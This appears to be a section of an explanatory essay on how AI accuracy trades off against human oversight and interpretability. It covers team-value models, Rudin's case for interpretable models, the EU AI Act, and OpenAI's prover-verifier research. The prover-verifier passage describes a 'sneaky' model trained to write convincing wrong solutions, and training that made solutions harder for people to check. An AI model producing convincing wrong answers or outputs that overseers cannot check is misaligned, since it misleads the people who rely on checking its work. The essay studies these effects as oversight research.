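*p* ≥ *a* − *λ*/(1 + *β*)

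The team's value is the sum of these values over all the cases. Suppose that *a* is 1, *β* is 1 and *λ* is 0.5. The person then accepts whenever the system is at least 75 percent likely to be right. Here are two invented systems, each advising on 100 cases:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in which it is 90% likely to be right | 50 | 70 |
| Remaining cases | 50, at 70% | 30, at 50% |
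| Accuracy on its own | 80% | 78% |
| Value of accepted cases | 40 | 56 |
| Value of cases the person solves | 25 | 15 |
| Team value | 65 | 71 |

System A is more accurate, but the team does better with System B. System B does poorly on the remaining 30 cases, but this does no harm because the person solves those anyway.

The person in this example sees a perfectly accurate confidence figure, so more feedback about the system's reliability could not close the gap, but a display that made cases quicker to solve could. If *λ* fell to 0.25, the totals would be 77.5 and 78.5, and the two systems would be almost equally useful. The penalty for mistakes matters too. If *β* is 5 and *λ* is 0.5 again, the person needs almost 92 percent confidence to accept, so they solve every case and get a value of 50 with either system.

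Bansal and colleagues then trained systems to maximise expected team value directly. This measure replaces *p* with the probability that the system gave to the correct answer. They used two artificial datasets and four real ones on credit, repeat offending and deaths in hospital. On one artificial dataset, this training lowered a simple classifier's accuracy from 86 to 69 percent, but raised its expected team value from 0.524 to above 0.6 per case and the payoff from its actual answers from 0.593 to 0.654.

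On all four real datasets, however, the actual payoff fell for both types of classifier. On the hospital data, for example, the simple classifier's expected value rose from 0.694 to 0.760, but its actual payoff dropped from 0.800 to 0.765. A system can raise the expected value without earning more by becoming more confident in answers it already gets right. The model shows that the most accurate system is not necessarily the best one for a team, but the experiments don't show that designers can reliably find a better one. The experiments also used simulated choices instead of human participants.

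On one of the credit datasets, a team may not need the adviser at all. The most accurate simple classifier was right 73 percent of the time, but the expected team value with it was 0.487, slightly less than the 0.5 a person would get by solving every case alone. When Bansal and colleagues trained for team value instead, the system learned to be uncertain about every case, which left all the work to the person.

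A system's confidence is often unreliable, so people make up their own rules about when to trust the system. Bansal and colleagues give the example of drivers who learn to override a car's automation in certain weather or sun glare. Such rules are easier to learn if the system's errors follow a simple and consistent pattern. Making errors follow such a pattern is a form of expectation matching, and it may be more realistic for a learned system than making its calculations easy to follow.

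Another possibility is to use the system's uncertainty to determine who handles each case. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which the system proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with a guaranteed probability. If the set has only one answer, the system acts on it. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. For certain tasks, people made more accurate decisions when choosing from such a set, which gives them useful information without explaining the algorithm.

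### Rudin's objection

Rudin calls it a myth that more accurate models must be less interpretable. She says that when the data consist of meaningful quantities in a table, complex models often perform no better than much simpler ones. This challenges the first premise of the tradeoff, that complex algorithms are often more capable. If she is right about a particular problem, there is no tradeoff for a display to mitigate.

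One of her examples is a model that a computer learned from data on people in Broward County, Florida. It predicts that a person will be arrested within two years if he or she is

- aged 18 to 20 and male;
- aged 21 to 23, with two or three prior offences;
- of any age, with more than three prior offences.

COMPAS uses more than 130 factors and has similar error rates on the same data. It also gives people more chances to make mistakes. If clerks mistype 1 percent of entries, about 73 percent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

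The COMPAS comparison shows that a secret model is not necessarily better than a simple public one, but it is weaker evidence about the most capable learned models. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin says it would probably be interpretable if its owner published it. Her work on predicting electrical failures in New York's power grid is more relevant. She and her colleagues had messy records, some from the 1890s, and the algorithms they tried on a fixed dataset differed in performance by at most 1 percent. Readable models let engineers spot errors in the data and false assumptions, and correcting these improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did.

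Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, explains why this might be common. When outcomes are partly random, as with manhole fires, no model can predict them very well, and many different models do about equally well. A large enough collection of good models probably includes some simple ones. The argument is weaker when the input fully determines the outcome. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, so a complex model can keep improving by picking up finer detail. Rudin accepts that neural networks dominate work on images and language.

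Recent comparisons on tabular data mostly support her, with some reservations. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) scores models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a negative one. On 24 real datasets, LightGBM, a black-box method, averaged 0.9094, and the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which is supposed to be interpretable, averaged 0.9080. But the EBM averaged 2,278 components, while Rudin's idea of a simple model is one that fits on an index card or a sheet of paper. The paper's more compact models scored 0.6 to 1.4 percentage points below the leaders and still had around 100 components. An operator would probably struggle to read either kind during an upset.

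In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026), an EBM outperformed XGBoost, a black-box method, on a collection of regression problems. The EBM used combinations of inputs suggested by a large pretrained model. Building a readable model may therefore depend on an unreadable one, though the operator would only have to supervise the readable one.

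*Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) cites research for and against a tradeoff between accuracy and interpretability. In a comparison across 16 pharmaceutical tasks, opaque models were only slightly more accurate than interpretable ones. A study of real policy decisions found no direct tradeoff between accuracy and explainability. It also found that interpretable models were not inherently easier to explain, which undermines the other half of Rudin's case.

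Interpretable models can also take more time and expertise to build. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that the ones designed to produce the sparsest models took significantly longer to train. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) adds that matching a black box's accuracy may require a lot of specialist knowledge, and it quotes physicists at the Large Hadron Collider who still expect a tradeoff when a neural network is involved. Rudin concedes the extra effort but thinks it is worthwhile when mistakes are expensive. It may well be worthwhile for a refinery that runs one controller for ten years.

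Nearly all these comparisons concern predictions, while a controller acts repeatedly, and each action changes the data it receives next. Rudin's argument from randomness may also apply less well to plants, where physics makes the response to more steam fairly regular. The only way to find out whether a readable controller would perform as well in a given plant may be to build both kinds. Rudin has suggested requiring organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate an interpretable alternative would be. A plant manager could ask a supplier for the same comparison, and if the two performed equally well, the readable controller would be the obvious choice.

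### Answers that people can no longer check

A language model is too complex to write out as a short set of rules, so people who supervise one often have to judge its answers instead of its workings. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI studied whether training affects how easily people can do this. They trained models from the GPT-4 family to write solutions to grade-school maths problems.

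In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues rewarded a model only for getting the right final answer. The model became much more accurate, but it wrote longer solutions, began solving each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. Human contractors had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. They were slower and less accurate on solutions from later in the model's training, and made nearly twice as many errors on the highly trained model's solutions as on less optimised ones. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model could not solve reliably, where a checker is most useful.

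This is the clearest example of the tradeoff in a learned system, because the same training that made the model more capable also made it harder to supervise. To reduce the problem, Kirchner and colleagues trained the model to produce solutions that a much smaller model could check:

1. Train the small model to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. Train the large model in two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that the small model finds convincing. In the "sneaky" role, it earns one for convincing *incorrect* solutions.
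3. Add the new solutions to the small model's training data and repeat.

Over several rounds, the small model became harder to fool and the helpful solutions became more accurate. People could check these solutions about as well as those from before the training. Training was unstable when the small model was very small, and when it was as large as the solver, the solutions were accurate but hard to check.

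The checkable model was less accurate than the one trained for correctness alone. OpenAI says it kept half of the other model's improvement. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the results at about 60 percent correct for the checkable model and 80 percent for the other. Kirchner and colleagues call this difference a "legibility tax".

Whether the loss of accuracy is worthwhile depends on how much better people can check the solutions. The figures below combine these accuracies with invented rates at which people judge a solution correctly.

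| Per 100 problems | Correct solutions | People judge correctly | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for correctness only | 80 | 70% | 56 | 6 |
| Trained to be checkable | 60 | 85% | 51 | 6 |
| Correct *and* checkable | 80 | 85% | 68 | 3 |

Here people err half as often when checking the checkable model's solutions, but that model produces twice as many wrong ones. They therefore end up with just as many wrong solutions and fewer correct ones, so clearer answers alone do not make the checkable model the better choice.

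Kirchner and colleagues suspected that their experiment made the tradeoff look worse than it is, because the model had to use the same text to work out the answer and to justify it. They suggested separating the two tasks. Kim and Lee tried this by training one model to solve problems and then a second, the translator, to rewrite the first model's solutions in a form that a smaller model could check. The translator gains reward for a convincing solution if the original answer is right and loses reward for a convincing solution if the original answer is wrong.

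On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0 percent of the time and the translated solutions 56.9 percent. A model that Kim and Lee trained with a version of the older method was right only 22.3 percent of the time. Translating the solver's solutions is much like keeping a plant's best controller and adding a better display, so it could be the remedy Lee and Seppelt had in mind, but Kim and Lee didn't test whether people could check the translated solutions more easily. They observed only that these became shorter and better organised.

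A translated solution also may not reflect how the solver reached its answer. Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it has the same final answer as the original, even if the steps differ. This may be enough for maths, because a person can check the steps without knowing where they came from. An operator can't check a controller's move this way if its justification depends on a forecast that nobody can verify for an hour. Both papers used simple maths problems with known answers, so their results give little indication of how large the tax would be in other work.

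### What European law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. According to Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight*, the overseer must have access to information about the system's capabilities and limitations, be able to detect and deal with problems, avoid relying too much on the system, and be able to stop it or change its operation. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

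Sterz and colleagues argue that overseers need four things to reduce risk: the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and the intention to do the job properly. Of these, explanations can directly improve only the knowledge. They add that this knowledge can be incomplete, as long as the overseer can recognise a risk and knows which action would reduce it. An overseer could meet that standard without understanding any of a neural network's weights, provided that someone has tested the network well enough to know where it fails.

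An overseer who has all this knowledge can still run out of time to act. Saghafian and colleagues cite a review of automated driving in which people often needed about 27 seconds to recover from another task before taking over. At 100 km/h, a car travels 750 metres in that time.
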